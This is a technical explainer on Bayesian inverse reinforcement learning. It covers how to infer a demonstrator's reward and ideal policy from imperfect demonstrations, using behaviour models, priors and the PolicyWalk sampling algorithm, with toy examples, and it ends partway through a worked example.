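# Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning: inferring what an imperfect demonstrator was trying to do

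## What imperfect demonstrations can reveal about the intended policy

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning is a family of statistical methods that use a record of someone's actions to infer what they were trying to achieve. The aim is represented as a reward function, which assigns each situation a number for how desirable it is. The methods produce a probability distribution over the reward functions that could explain the record. The wider field, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), dates from the late 1990s. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists applications that include learning helicopter manoeuvres from an expert pilot, predicting taxi routes and anticipating pedestrians' movements.

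Many IRL methods assume that the demonstrator behaves optimally, but real demonstrators misjudge distances, forget steps and get tired. A method that can separate such errors from the demonstrator's aim can infer the policy the demonstrator would have followed without those errors, rather than just copy the observed behavior.

### Markov decision processes

IRL usually describes behaviour with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. At each step the demonstrator is in a state s and takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s, a, s′). These transition probabilities are called the dynamics. The model also contains a reward function R and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it is delayed.

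A policy π is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Its value in state s is the total discounted reward that someone who follows it from s can expect:

V^π(s) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …], starting from s₀ = s

An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state. The Q-value Q*(s, a) rates a single action: it is the total discounted reward expected after taking a in s and acting optimally from then on. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that gave the method its name, let the reward depend on the state alone, and in that case

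Q*(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V*(s′)

where the sum runs over all next states s′ and V* is the value of an optimal policy. In every state an optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q-value.

Suppose a worker pushes a cart round a ring-shaped corridor with seven stopping places. Each run starts at the storeroom, with the loading dock two places to the left and the canteen two places to the right. Reaching the dock earns a reward of 10 and ends the run, every other place earns nothing, and γ is 0.9. Going left takes two steps to reach the dock, so Q*(storeroom, left) = 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. Stepping right and then turning back takes four steps, so Q*(storeroom, right) = 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.6. The difference of 1.5 is the value lost by taking one wrong step and then acting optimally.

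### The inverse problem and its three targets

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a good policy. Russell (1998), in the extended abstract *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, posed the reverse problem: determine the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs and a model of its environment. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave three algorithms for MDPs. Two need the demonstrator's entire policy, and the third works from a finite set of recorded paths. All three assume the observed behaviour is optimal, and all three must handle the many reward functions that fit it equally well.

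When a demonstrator can err, an observer might want to infer the policy the demonstrator followed, the reward the demonstrator was pursuing, or the ideal demonstrator's policy, which is the optimal policy for that reward even if the demonstrator never followed it. Suppose the worker steps left from the storeroom on nine runs and right on one. Judging from these ten runs, the worker's policy is to step left with probability 0.9. The reward pursued may well be delivery to the dock. If so, the ideal demonstrator's policy is to step left every time.

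Given the dynamics, a reward determines which policies are optimal, but a policy is usually optimal for many rewards. An observer who wants only the ideal policy for the same building therefore does not need the exact reward. For example, raising the dock's reward from 10 to 20 does not change the best direction to step.

The ideal demonstrator's policy is still hard to infer because nobody has observed it. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use data only from suboptimal demonstrators and ask when such data are enough to recover the rewards under which the unseen optimal policy is optimal. They also point out that a common shortcut, choosing the reward under which the demonstrations are most probable, tends to assign high reward to whatever the demonstrators did often, even where it was not optimal.

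### Why infer a reward instead of copying

*Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration* (Michini, 2013) divides methods of learning from demonstration into those that learn a policy and those that learn a description of the task, usually a reward function. Learning a policy is more direct, since it only requires a mapping from states to actions that matches the demonstrations. But the demonstrations include mistakes, so a program that reproduces how often the worker took each action will push the cart the wrong way on one run in ten.

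There is a cheap repair, which is to take the demonstrator's most frequent action in each state. It works for the storeroom. It fails wherever the demonstrator makes the same mistake most of the time, and it has little to go on in a state that the record contains only once. In a state that the record does not contain at all, a copied policy has no action to offer unless the programmer adds some method of generalising. A reward function can fill such gaps, because planning with it yields an action everywhere. (The reward of the unvisited states still has to come from somewhere, for example from features that they share with visited ones.)

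The advantage of inferring the reward over copying the policy is even clearer when the dynamics change. Suppose builders put up a barrier immediately to the left of the storeroom. The copied policy now runs the cart into the barrier nine times out of ten. An observer who has inferred that the reward is at the dock can replan on the new map and send the cart round to the right, which takes five steps instead of two. Arora and Doshi, who credit Russell with the idea, point out that much smaller changes can spoil a copied policy, such as a change in how noisy the transitions are.

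This advantage depends on having inferred the right reward, or one near enough. A reward on the first place to the left of the storeroom would explain the nine leftward steps just as well as a reward on the dock. But with the barrier up, a cart following the optimal policy for that reward would go past the dock to the wrong place. A theorem in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that this problem arises for a wide class of assumptions about behaviour. What an observer can learn under one set of dynamics may not be enough to identify the right optimal policy under another.

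Demonstrations in more than one environment can help recover a reward that transfers to new ones. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which two demonstrators with the same reward and sufficiently different dynamics are enough for transfer to any dynamics, and under which one demonstrator is enough for transfer to small local changes in the dynamics. To reduce the number of demonstrations needed, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) choose the environments deliberately in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method first cycles through the available dynamics to get a reliable estimate of the reward, then picks the dynamics that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. In their experiments, it needed significantly fewer demonstrations.

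### Bayes' rule for rewards

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Here the evidence is the record O, a list of state-action pairs (s₁, a₁) to (sₖ, aₖ). The observer begins with a prior, which gives each candidate reward R a probability P(R) before any data come in. A behavioural model then supplies the probability of each recorded action on the supposition that R was the demonstrator's reward. In the model that Ramachandran and Amir chose, an action becomes more probable as its Q-value rises. The posterior, the probability of R after seeing the record, is

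P(R | O) = P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × … × P(aₖ | sₖ, R) / P(O)

A reward function gains credence in proportion to how probable it makes the recorded actions. The denominator P(O) is the same for every reward function and only makes the posterior add up to one. The rule, which takes the behavioural model and the prior as its two inputs, has stayed the same since 2007, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still starts from it.

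The worker's reward could be 10 at the dock, 10 at the canteen, or 10 at both, with equal prior probability. We assume that the worker takes the better first step four times in five, and steps either way with equal probability when both are equally good. Nine steps to the left and one to the right then give the following results.

| Where the reward lies | Probability of the ten recorded steps | Posterior |
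|---|---|---|
| Dock only | 0.8⁹ × 0.2 ≈ 0.027 | 96.5% |
| Dock and canteen | 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 | 3.5% |
| Canteen only | 0.2⁹ × 0.8 ≈ 0.0000004 | about 0.001% |

If we assumed perfect behaviour, we would have to conclude that the worker was indifferent between dock and canteen, because only indifference makes both steps optimal. Once we allow for mistakes, the one step to the right counts against the dock without ruling it out. We can also be more certain about the policy than about the reward, because stepping left is optimal under both of the first two candidates, which together hold more than 99.99% of the posterior.

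Ramachandran and Amir keep the whole distribution over rewards because a typical record holds too little information to single out one reward. They distinguish two uses for this distribution. Reward learning estimates the reward for its own sake, for instance to model how animals learn or how a poker opponent values money. Apprenticeship learning, which includes the search for the ideal demonstrator's policy, uses the reward to decide how to act.

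### A posterior over policies

Bayes' rule works equally well when the hypotheses are policies instead of reward functions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, build an imitator this way. It starts with a finite or countable list of candidate policies, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step it ranks the candidates by posterior weight and keeps those whose weight is at least a small fraction c of the combined weight of the candidate itself and all those ranked above it. The imitator's probability of taking each action is the lowest probability that any remaining candidate assigns to it. When the remaining candidates disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and with the leftover probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

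In the toy example, a travel agent sends restaurant requests on behalf of three fussy clients. A client quits once it becomes clear that the requests no longer follow the mix they want. The imitator has about half a million candidate policies, and c is 10⁻¹⁴. At one point in one run, the surviving candidates gave a particular request probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44, so the imitator used 0.11. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it consulted the agent an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit.

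If the true policy is on the list with prior weight w, it stays among the surviving policies forever with probability at least 1 − c/w. If it does stay, the imitator's choices converge to the demonstrator's. Queries become rarer, and events that would have been extremely unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator. This last result requires that the environment and the demonstrator react to an action in the same way whoever chose it. The environment never has to reset, and the demonstrator's policy may depend on the whole history. However, these results assume that the true policy is on the list, which Cohen and colleagues concede is unrealistic in many settings.

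However, the imitator converges to the actual demonstrator, faults included. Applied to the worker, it would learn to step right one time in ten, and more data would only make it more certain of that figure. This is the correct result for someone who wants events to unfold as they would have under the demonstrator. In a discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen's forum post about the paper, Vanessa Kosoy contrasted it with her own work on learning from an advisor. She needed stronger assumptions because she wanted near-optimal performance, which the advisor does not achieve. Action probabilities alone don't show which actions are errors, so identifying the errors requires an assumption about what the actions were for and how they go wrong.

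Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, infer policy and reward together. They put a prior on rewards and, for each reward, a prior on the policies that someone pursuing it might follow. The data then yield a joint posterior that distinguishes the demonstrator's actual policy from the best policy for the demonstrator's reward. In their experiments, the policies computed from the inferred rewards did better than the demonstrated behaviour, judged by the demonstrator's own preferences.

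### The assumptions

Basic Bayesian IRL assumes that the dynamics are known. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis show that the transition probabilities cancel out of Bayes' rule because they do not depend on the reward. The dynamics still affect the inference through the Q-values, so an observer who does not know about the barrier will interpret every step to the right as a mistake. A prior over possible dynamics can relax the assumption of known dynamics, but the observer must then infer the dynamics as well as the reward.

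The basic method also assumes that the observer sees all the demonstrator's states and actions, and that the demonstrator follows a stationary policy, meaning one that does not change over time. Ramachandran and Amir add that the demonstrator must be trying to maximise reward rather than, for example, taking random actions to explore. A demonstrator who learned the task beforehand, even imperfectly, satisfies these conditions, but a worker who is still learning the way around the building during the first few runs does not. The formula above would give that worker's early detours the same weight as later actions when inferring the goal.

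The observer has to supply the prior and the behavioural model. The behavioural model determines how much a surprising action counts against a reward, so it can greatly affect what the observer infers from the worker's ten runs. If the observer assumes that the worker takes the better step 99% of the time instead of 80%, the posterior probability of "dock only" falls from 96.5% to 90%. At 99.9% it falls to 50%, and the observer can no longer tell whether the step to the right was a slip or a sign that the worker was just as happy to go to the canteen.

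## Modelling the demonstrator's mistakes

Bayesian IRL usually uses the Boltzmann model of behaviour, in which an action's probability grows exponentially with its Q-value. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* still treats it as the standard choice. The Boltzmann model suits demonstrators whose mistakes are random and rarely serious, but other kinds of error need different models.

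### The Boltzmann model

Ramachandran and Amir wanted actions with high Q-values to be more probable, and they picked an exponential because it meets that requirement and is easy to work with. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, gives a stronger reason, building on an argument that the psychologist Duncan Luce published in 1959. Suppose that the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their Q-values, so that a third action cannot affect it. Suppose also that better actions are more probable. Write ψ(d) for the ratio that goes with a difference of d. For any three actions a, b and c, the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c must equal the ratio of a to c, so

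ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂)

The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(αd) with α above zero. Each action's probability is therefore proportional to exp(αQ*(s, a)). Dividing by the sum over all available actions makes the probabilities add up to one:

P(a | s, R) = exp(αQ*(s, a)) / Z(s, R), where Z(s, R) = Σ exp(αQ*(s, b)), summed over all actions b

These fractions are the action probabilities that Bayes' rule multiplies together. The denominator, Z, is a normaliser that depends on both the state and the candidate reward. Ramachandran and Amir write a normaliser for each state-action pair and then combine them into one constant, which makes it easy to forget that Z depends on the reward. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write out the sum that defines Z.

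The confidence parameter α sets how strongly the Q-values affect the choice of action. At α = 0, every exponential equals 1, so each of n actions has probability 1/n whatever the reward is, and the demonstrations leave the prior unchanged. As α approaches infinity, the probability of the best action approaches 1 (split equally if there are ties), and a single action that is suboptimal under a reward rules that reward out. The value of α is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward and halving α gives the same probabilities. A wrong value can distort the inference, so some methods estimate α from the data.

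An action whose Q-value is Δ below the best action's is exp(−αΔ) times as probable as the best action. With α = 2, this ratio is 82% for a shortfall of 0.1, 14% for a shortfall of 1, and 0.25% for a shortfall of 3. For the worker with the cart, stepping right from the storeroom has a Q-value about 1.5 below stepping left, so with an α of about 0.9 the worker steps left four times in five. At the canteen the gap is only about 0.7, because the two routes to the dock take three and four steps, so with the same α the worker goes the wrong way about one time in three. A model with a fixed error rate would make the two mistakes equally common.

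### A courier with two routes

A courier takes route A on eight of ten days and route B on two. Before seeing these choices, the observer considers three hypotheses equally likely: A is better by 1, B is better by 1, or the two are equal. Each day's choice has no effect on later days, so the Q-values of the two routes differ by these amounts. With α = 2, the courier takes the better route on any one day with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.8808.

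| Hypothesis | Probability of A on one day | Probability of the ten choices | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better by 1 | 0.8808 | 0.8808⁸ × 0.1192² ≈ 0.00515 | about 0.84 |
| B better by 1 | 0.1192 | 0.1192⁸ × 0.8808² ≈ 0.00000003 | about 0.000005 |
| Equal | 0.5 | 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098 | about 0.16 |

A program that copies the courier takes A on 80% of days, whereas the inferred ideal policy is to take A every day. This policy has a posterior probability of more than 99.999% of being optimal.

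This result depends on the normaliser. Without it, the score of a hypothesis would be just the exponential of α times the total Q-value of the chosen actions, so a hypothesis could score higher simply by assigning a higher value to everything. "Both routes are worth 1" would score e²⁰, and "A is worth 1 and B is worth nothing" would score e¹⁶, which is about 55 times lower. "Both routes are worth nothing" would score only 1, even though it predicts the same behaviour as "both routes are worth 1".

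The result also depends on how the observer lists the actions. Suppose route A runs along a street with two pavements, and the observer counts each as a separate route. If all routes are equally good, the courier should now take some version of A on two days in three, which fits the record well. The posterior for "A is better" therefore drops from 84% to about 35%, and "equal" rises to about 65%. Pitis identifies near-duplicate actions as the main weakness of the Boltzmann model. The usual remedy is the nested logit model, in which the demonstrator first chooses a group of similar actions and then an action within it.

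The formula does not settle whether the two B days were mistakes. Economists derive the same formula by assuming that a person always chooses optimally, but that each option carries a random bonus or penalty the observer cannot see. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) sets out this equivalence, which holds when the random terms follow a Gumbel distribution. On that reading, the courier may have taken B because of a traffic jam on A. The ten choices have the same probability under either reading, so calling the B days mistakes is an assumption the observer makes.

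### Optimal and soft Q-values

Maximum-entropy IRL is closely related and also uses exponentials. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assign probabilities to whole paths instead of single actions. They choose the distribution over paths with the greatest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread, among those that match the demonstrator's average behaviour on a set of features, such as miles driven on each type of road. When each action has only one possible outcome, a path's probability is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

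The maximum-entropy and Boltzmann models differ when there are three equally good paths from one place to another, two of which share their first step and then split. The maximum-entropy model gives each path a probability of one third. The Boltzmann model gives each direction at the first step a probability of one half, because the two are equally good, so the path that stands alone gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. Under the Boltzmann model, a path with many junctions therefore loses probability at each of them, and the best path can end up less probable than a worse one.

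A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, also handles actions with uncertain outcomes. It assumes that the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping choices random. The action probabilities still have the Boltzmann form, but with a soft Q-value in place of Q*:

Q_soft(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V_soft(s′)

V_soft(s) = (1/α) log Σ exp(αQ_soft(s, b))

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this as ordinary planning with the maximum over actions replaced by a soft maximum. With n actions, a state's soft value exceeds its best Q-value by at most (1/α) log n. The excess is largest when many actions are nearly as good as the best. In the three-path example, with no discounting, the junction is worth (1/α) log 2 more than the lone path, so the first step is twice as likely to be towards the junction as towards the lone path, and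 each of the three paths again has probability one third.

With Q*, the demonstrator rates each action as if no further mistakes would follow. With soft Q-values, the demonstrator prefers to keep good alternatives open. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a traveller who takes a direct train instead of a slightly faster route with several connections, any of which the traveller might miss. The soft model roughly captures this caution. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) uses a self-consistent variant, whose Q-values account for the demonstrator's future mistakes. The courier's choice of route has no later steps, so all three versions give the same answer there.

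In longer tasks, the choice of model can affect predictions. Ziebart and colleagues fitted both kinds of model to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and tested them on 7,403 other trips. The most probable route under the maximum-entropy model matched 78.8% of the distance driven, against 77.3% for the model based on Q*. The maximum-entropy model also assigned a higher probability to the routes the drivers took. These results favour it for predicting drivers, but the test did not measure how well either model recovers an ideal driver's policy.

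### Occasional gross slips

The Boltzmann model with a single α assigns almost no probability to very bad errors. With α = 2, if A were better by 10 instead of 1, the probability of a trip along B would be about two in a billion. One such trip would make the observer abandon the hypothesis, even if the courier had just been half asleep that morning.

Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014), in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, give every action its own reliability α between 0 and 1. They write α = exp(−g²) and give g a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. The peak keeps α close to 1 for most actions, while the tails let it drop close to 0 for a few. The algorithm alternates between estimating the reward and estimating each action's reliability, so an action that makes no sense under the current reward loses its influence on the next estimate.

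A simpler model shows why this helps. Suppose the courier picks a route at random on one day in five and otherwise takes the better one. If A is better by 10, the probability of choosing A on any one day is 0.9, and the ten choices have a probability of about 0.0043. That is more than four times their probability if the routes are equally good, so the two days on which the courier chose B do not rule out the hypothesis that A is better by 10.

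Zheng and colleagues tested their method on artificial grids in which 10% of the paths came from very unreliable demonstrators. It recovered the rewards more accurately than both Ramachandran and Amir's method and a version with a Gaussian prior, whose tails are too short to fully discount a gross error. They also tested it on taxi records from Shenzhen, where most trips carried passengers but about 10% were by empty taxis or drivers making obvious detours. Their method was better at predicting the normal trips and at identifying the abnormal ones.

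This model suits large, unfiltered records in which most actions are good and a few are badly wrong. It is less suitable when errors are common, or when the demonstrator keeps making the same error, because a repeated error can look like a preference.

### Biases and false beliefs

Some errors are systematic. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of a smoker who wants to quit but smokes every day. Someone using a Boltzmann model would infer that the smoker values smoking, and more days of data would only strengthen that inference.

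They model two causes of such errors. One is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, and a larger k means more impatience. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, then switch to the $100 when day 30 comes. The other cause is a false belief about the world. The demonstrator assigns probabilities to possible situations, such as whether a shop is open, uses them to plan, and updates them after each observation.

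A person with hyperbolic discounting may or may not foresee these changes of mind. Evans and colleagues illustrate both cases with people walking to lunch. Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest path, which passes a doughnut shop, and gives in when she gets near it. She is naive, meaning she expects her future self to share her present priorities. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she foresees the temptation and takes a longer path to avoid it. Both still choose each action by a Boltzmann rule, but the values in the exponent now account for their discounting and beliefs.

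The observer then computes a joint posterior over preferences, beliefs, impatience, the type of planner and α. In one test, a person ate at the doughnut shop on two of three walks and took the long path to the café on the other. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts, so it treated the visit to the café as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% thought the person preferred the café.

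An observer should choose this kind of model when there is independent reason to suspect a specific bias or mistaken belief. Seeing choices from several situations also helps, since the long path is informative only because a shorter one was available. The drawback is that more explanations fit the same actions. If a third restaurant, a noodle shop, is closed, then Beth's path could also mean that she wanted noodles and didn't know about the closure. The observer also has to decide what counts as an error. Evans and colleagues take the undiscounted preferences as the real ones, so they treat the pull of the nearby doughnut shop as a temptation and not as part of what the person wants.

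### Limited choices

A demonstrator may also do badly because they couldn't do any better. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes someone using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. The person wants to keep the cup upright but can't control the arm well, and even their best attempt spills three quarters of the coffee. If the robot compares this attempt with every movement the arm could make, it infers that the person wanted to spill coffee.

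Jonnavittula and Losey address this by changing the normaliser. They apply the Boltzmann formula to whole movements and sum only over the demonstrator's choice set, the movements that this person could have produced. Spilling three quarters of a cup is evidence of trying to keep it upright when the alternative was dropping it. In the courier example, if roadworks had closed route A on the two days the courier took B, B would have been the only option, with probability 1 under every hypothesis. Those days would carry no information, and the posterior for "A is better" would rise from 84% to about 99%.

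The observer rarely knows the choice set exactly. For a demonstrator who always picks the best available movement, Jonnavittula and Losey prove that assuming too many choices can, in the worst case, make the robot certain of the wrong reward, while assuming too few can at worst leave it with its prior. They therefore prefer to assume too few, and build the choice set from the demonstrations plus similar or simpler variations, such as noisy copies. Waiting for the person to demonstrate every choice would take too long. If the person can either tilt the cup or flip it over, and has an α of 5 with rewards scaled from 0 to 1, there is at most a 29% chance that flipping appears even once in 50 demonstrations. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) adds that the effect depends on the kind of mistake, since some wrong choice sets neither help nor harm on average.

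Habit can limit a demonstrator's choices as much as ability does. Cundy and Filan give the example of someone who takes a taxi across a city because they think only of taxis and walking, although borrowing a friend's bicycle would be faster. An observer who assumes the person considered the bicycle may wrongly conclude that they enjoy sitting in taxis. In Cundy and Filan's model, the demonstrator makes a Boltzmann choice among single actions and familiar routines, which may last many steps. The observer sees only the actions, so it has to sum the probabilities of all the sequences of routines that could have produced them. The number of sequences can grow exponentially, so the method is practical only for small problems or short lists of routines.

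A choice-set model is right when the observer knows something about what the demonstrator could do or would have considered, for instance because the demonstrator has a disability, is using a difficult control device or is following their usual routine.

### Good enough

The economist Herbert Simon argued that people facing hard decisions often satisfice, meaning they settle for an acceptable option instead of looking for the best. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to demonstrations. A novice who lands a simulated spacecraft without crashing may be content with a slow, jerky landing. In the paper's model, a demonstration is acceptable if its cost stays below a threshold that the observer doesn't know. The threshold can differ between parts of a task and change as the demonstrator gains skill or gets tired.

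If both of the courier's routes are good enough, habit or chance may decide between them, so the eight trips along A provide little evidence about which route is better. The observer learns only that both met the courier's standard. Under a Boltzmann model, the same trips would be evidence that A is better.

Shah and colleagues start with a list of features that the demonstrator would want to keep low, such as distance from the landing pad and speed of rotation. They train a policy to beat each demonstration on every feature by a margin, without inferring a reward or a posterior. A landing that does so is acceptable to the demonstrator whatever the weights on the features, as long as none is negative. Poor demonstrations soon stop affecting the training because the policy already beats them.

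This approach suits demonstrators who stop improving once the result is good enough, provided that the observer can list the relevant features and knows which direction is better for each. It works less well when the features conflict and the policy cannot improve them all at once. The observer then needs to know how much of one feature the demonstrator would give up for another, and satisficing demonstrations contain little information about that.

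## Choosing a prior and sampling the posterior: Ramachandran and Amir's method

Besides a behavioural model, the observer needs a prior over rewards and a practical way to handle a posterior with hundreds of dimensions. Ramachandran and Amir proposed several priors and an algorithm called PolicyWalk that samples rewards from the posterior.

Ramachandran and Amir give each state its own reward, so a problem with N states has N unknown rewards, usually limited to the range from −Rmax to Rmax. They leave actions out of the reward because demonstrations tend to carry little information about the value of an action in itself, and a more detailed reward could overfit.

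### What each prior assumes

When the observer has no other information, Ramachandran and Amir treat the rewards of different states as independent draws from one distribution. They justify this by the principle of maximum entropy, under which the observer assumes no structure without evidence for it. The first four priors in the table have this form, but under the Ising prior the rewards are not independent.

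| Prior | Density is proportional to | What it encodes |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1, for r between −Rmax and Rmax | Only the range is known |
| Gaussian | exp(−r²/2σ²) | Most rewards are small |
| Laplace | exp(−\|r\|/2σ) | Most rewards are negligible and a few may be large |
| Beta | 1/√(x(1 − x)), where x = r/Rmax | Rewards are either low or high, seldom in between |
| Ising | exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s)), first sum over neighbouring states | Similar states have similar rewards |

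The uniform prior favours some actions over others. Suppose that turning left at a junction leads to one room, turning right leads to a choice of two, and the reward depends only on the final room. With independent uniform rewards, each room is equally likely to be the best, so turning right is optimal with a prior probability of two thirds. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) proves that a prior built to correct this kind of bias in one environment can still give two policies unequal weight in another, even if the environments differ only in their discount factor.

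For observers who don't want to specify Rmax, Ramachandran and Amir also suggest an unbounded uniform prior, P(R) = 1 for every reward vector. This doesn't work for tasks that go on forever. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves behaviour unchanged, so the data cannot rule out arbitrarily large constants, and the posterior has infinite total mass and no mean.

The Gaussian and Laplace priors both favour small rewards, but they treat large ones differently. Suppose a reward of 10 at the loading dock would explain the worker's record as well as a reward of 2 at each of five places. The Laplace prior penalises the sum of the absolute rewards, which is 10 in both cases. The Gaussian prior penalises the sum of the squares, which is 100 for the dock alone and 20 for the five places, so it favours spreading the reward out. (The paper's Laplace density integrates to 2 instead of 1, but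 constant factors have no effect on the sampling.)

Ramachandran and Amir intend the Beta prior for planning problems, where most states have low or negative rewards and a few goal states have high ones. About 41% of its probability lies in the top and bottom tenths of the range, compared with 20% for a uniform distribution. However, their formula covers only rewards from 0 to Rmax, and its symmetry makes high rewards as likely as low ones. A Beta distribution with unequal parameters would be closer to their description.

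The Ising prior comes from the physics of magnets, where neighbouring atoms tend to line up. Ramachandran and Amir use it for adventure games in which a player searches a dungeon for treasure. Each state is a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether the player has the key and whether the door is locked, and two states are neighbours if they differ in one feature. Neighbours often have similar rewards. For example, once the player has the treasure, it no longer matters whether the door is locked. With the signs as printed, J must be negative for the prior to favour similar rewards in neighbouring states. If J = −0.5 and H = 0, the prior density is e (about 2.7) times as high for two neighbours with rewards of 1 and 1 as for two with rewards of 1 and −1.

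Other priors make the rewards depend on one another in different ways. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) replaces independent Beta distributions with a Dirichlet prior, under which the rewards are non-negative and sum to one. It does this partly to separate the reward from the confidence parameter α, since scaling up every reward has the same effect on behaviour as raising α.

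### Ng and Russell's algorithm as a posterior mode

Ramachandran and Amir state that when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known to the observer, the algorithm in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* returns the mode of the posterior, the single most probable reward, under a Laplace prior. This is because Ng and Russell penalize the sum of absolute rewards, and the logarithm of a Laplace density gives the same penalty with a strength of 1/(2σ). The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that this penalty, whose strength is adjustable, pushes the rewards of most states to zero.

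The rest of the equivalence is harder to check because the paper omits the proof. Ng and Russell look for a reward that makes the best action in each state much better than the second best. The 2007 posterior adds up the Q-values of the chosen actions and contains no term for the second-best action.

The gap between the two actions matters because optimality alone is a weak requirement. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) covers the case of a Gaussian prior and a fully observed policy. If the policy is optimal, the reward must satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so the posterior is the prior restricted to rewards that satisfy them, and finding its mode is a standard quadratic optimisation problem. But a reward of zero everywhere satisfies them all, since it makes every policy optimal. If the prior peaks at zero, the mode is therefore this useless reward. The observer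 can avoid this by choosing a prior with a different mean, or by requiring a gap, as Ng and Russell do.

In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim show that Ng and Russell's method for recorded paths finds the posterior mode under a uniform prior and a likelihood that falls exponentially as the demonstrator's estimated value drops further below the optimal value. Maximum-entropy IRL also finds a posterior mode under a uniform prior, but with a different likelihood for paths. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the preference among rewards as one of the main differences between IRL methods. Bayesian IRL makes this preference explicit in the prior.

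Ramachandran and Amir prefer the posterior mean to the mode because the posterior often has several peaks, and the highest may not be typical of the distribution as a whole. The mean also minimises the expected squared error of the estimated reward, and they prove that a policy that is optimal for the mean reward has the lowest expected policy loss.

### How PolicyWalk works

The posterior mean has no simple formula, even under a uniform prior. PolicyWalk therefore takes a random walk through the space of rewards that, in the long run, visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability. The average of the visited rewards approximates the mean. The method adapts the grid walk, one of the ways of sampling from high-dimensional regions that Vempala describes in *Geometric Random Walks* (2005).

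1. Restrict each state's reward to multiples of a small step δ, so that the possible reward vectors form a grid. Pick a random grid point R and find its optimal policy π by policy iteration. This standard method computes the values of a policy, switches each state to the action with the highest Q-value, and repeats until nothing changes.
2. Propose a neighbour R̃ by raising or lowering the reward of one randomly chosen state by δ.
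3. Compute the Q-values of the old policy π under R̃.
4. Check whether any state has an action with a higher Q-value than the one π takes there. If so, π is no longer optimal, and policy iteration starting from π finds the new optimal policy.
5. Move to R̃ with probability min{1, P(R̃ | O)/P(R | O)}. Otherwise stay at R and count it again. Then return to step 2.

The third step is cheap because the values of a fixed policy are linear in the rewards:

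V^π = (I − γT^π)⁻¹R

Here R and V^π are the vectors of state rewards and values, I is the identity matrix, and T^π is the matrix of transition probabilities under π. Raising one state's reward by δ raises the value of any starting state by δ times the expected discounted number of visits to the changed state. Since δ is small, the optimal policy often stays the same, and when it changes, a few rounds of policy iteration usually find the new one.

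The acceptance rule uses only the ratio of two posterior probabilities, so the denominator P(O) in Bayes' rule cancels. If the walk visits rewards in proportion to their posterior probability, the rule makes it move from R to R̃ as often as from R̃ to R, so those proportions don't change. The walk always rejects a proposal outside the permitted range because its prior probability is zero.

For example, suppose a guard can stay in the current room or cross to the other at each step, and the two rooms are A and B. Let γ = 0.5, α = 10 and δ = 0.1, with a uniform prior. The record shows the guard choosing to stay in B four times. The walk is at a reward of 0.3 for both rooms, and the stored policy is to go to B and stay there, which is optimal because the rewards are equal and so all policies are equally good. The algorithm now proposes raising the reward of A to 0.4.

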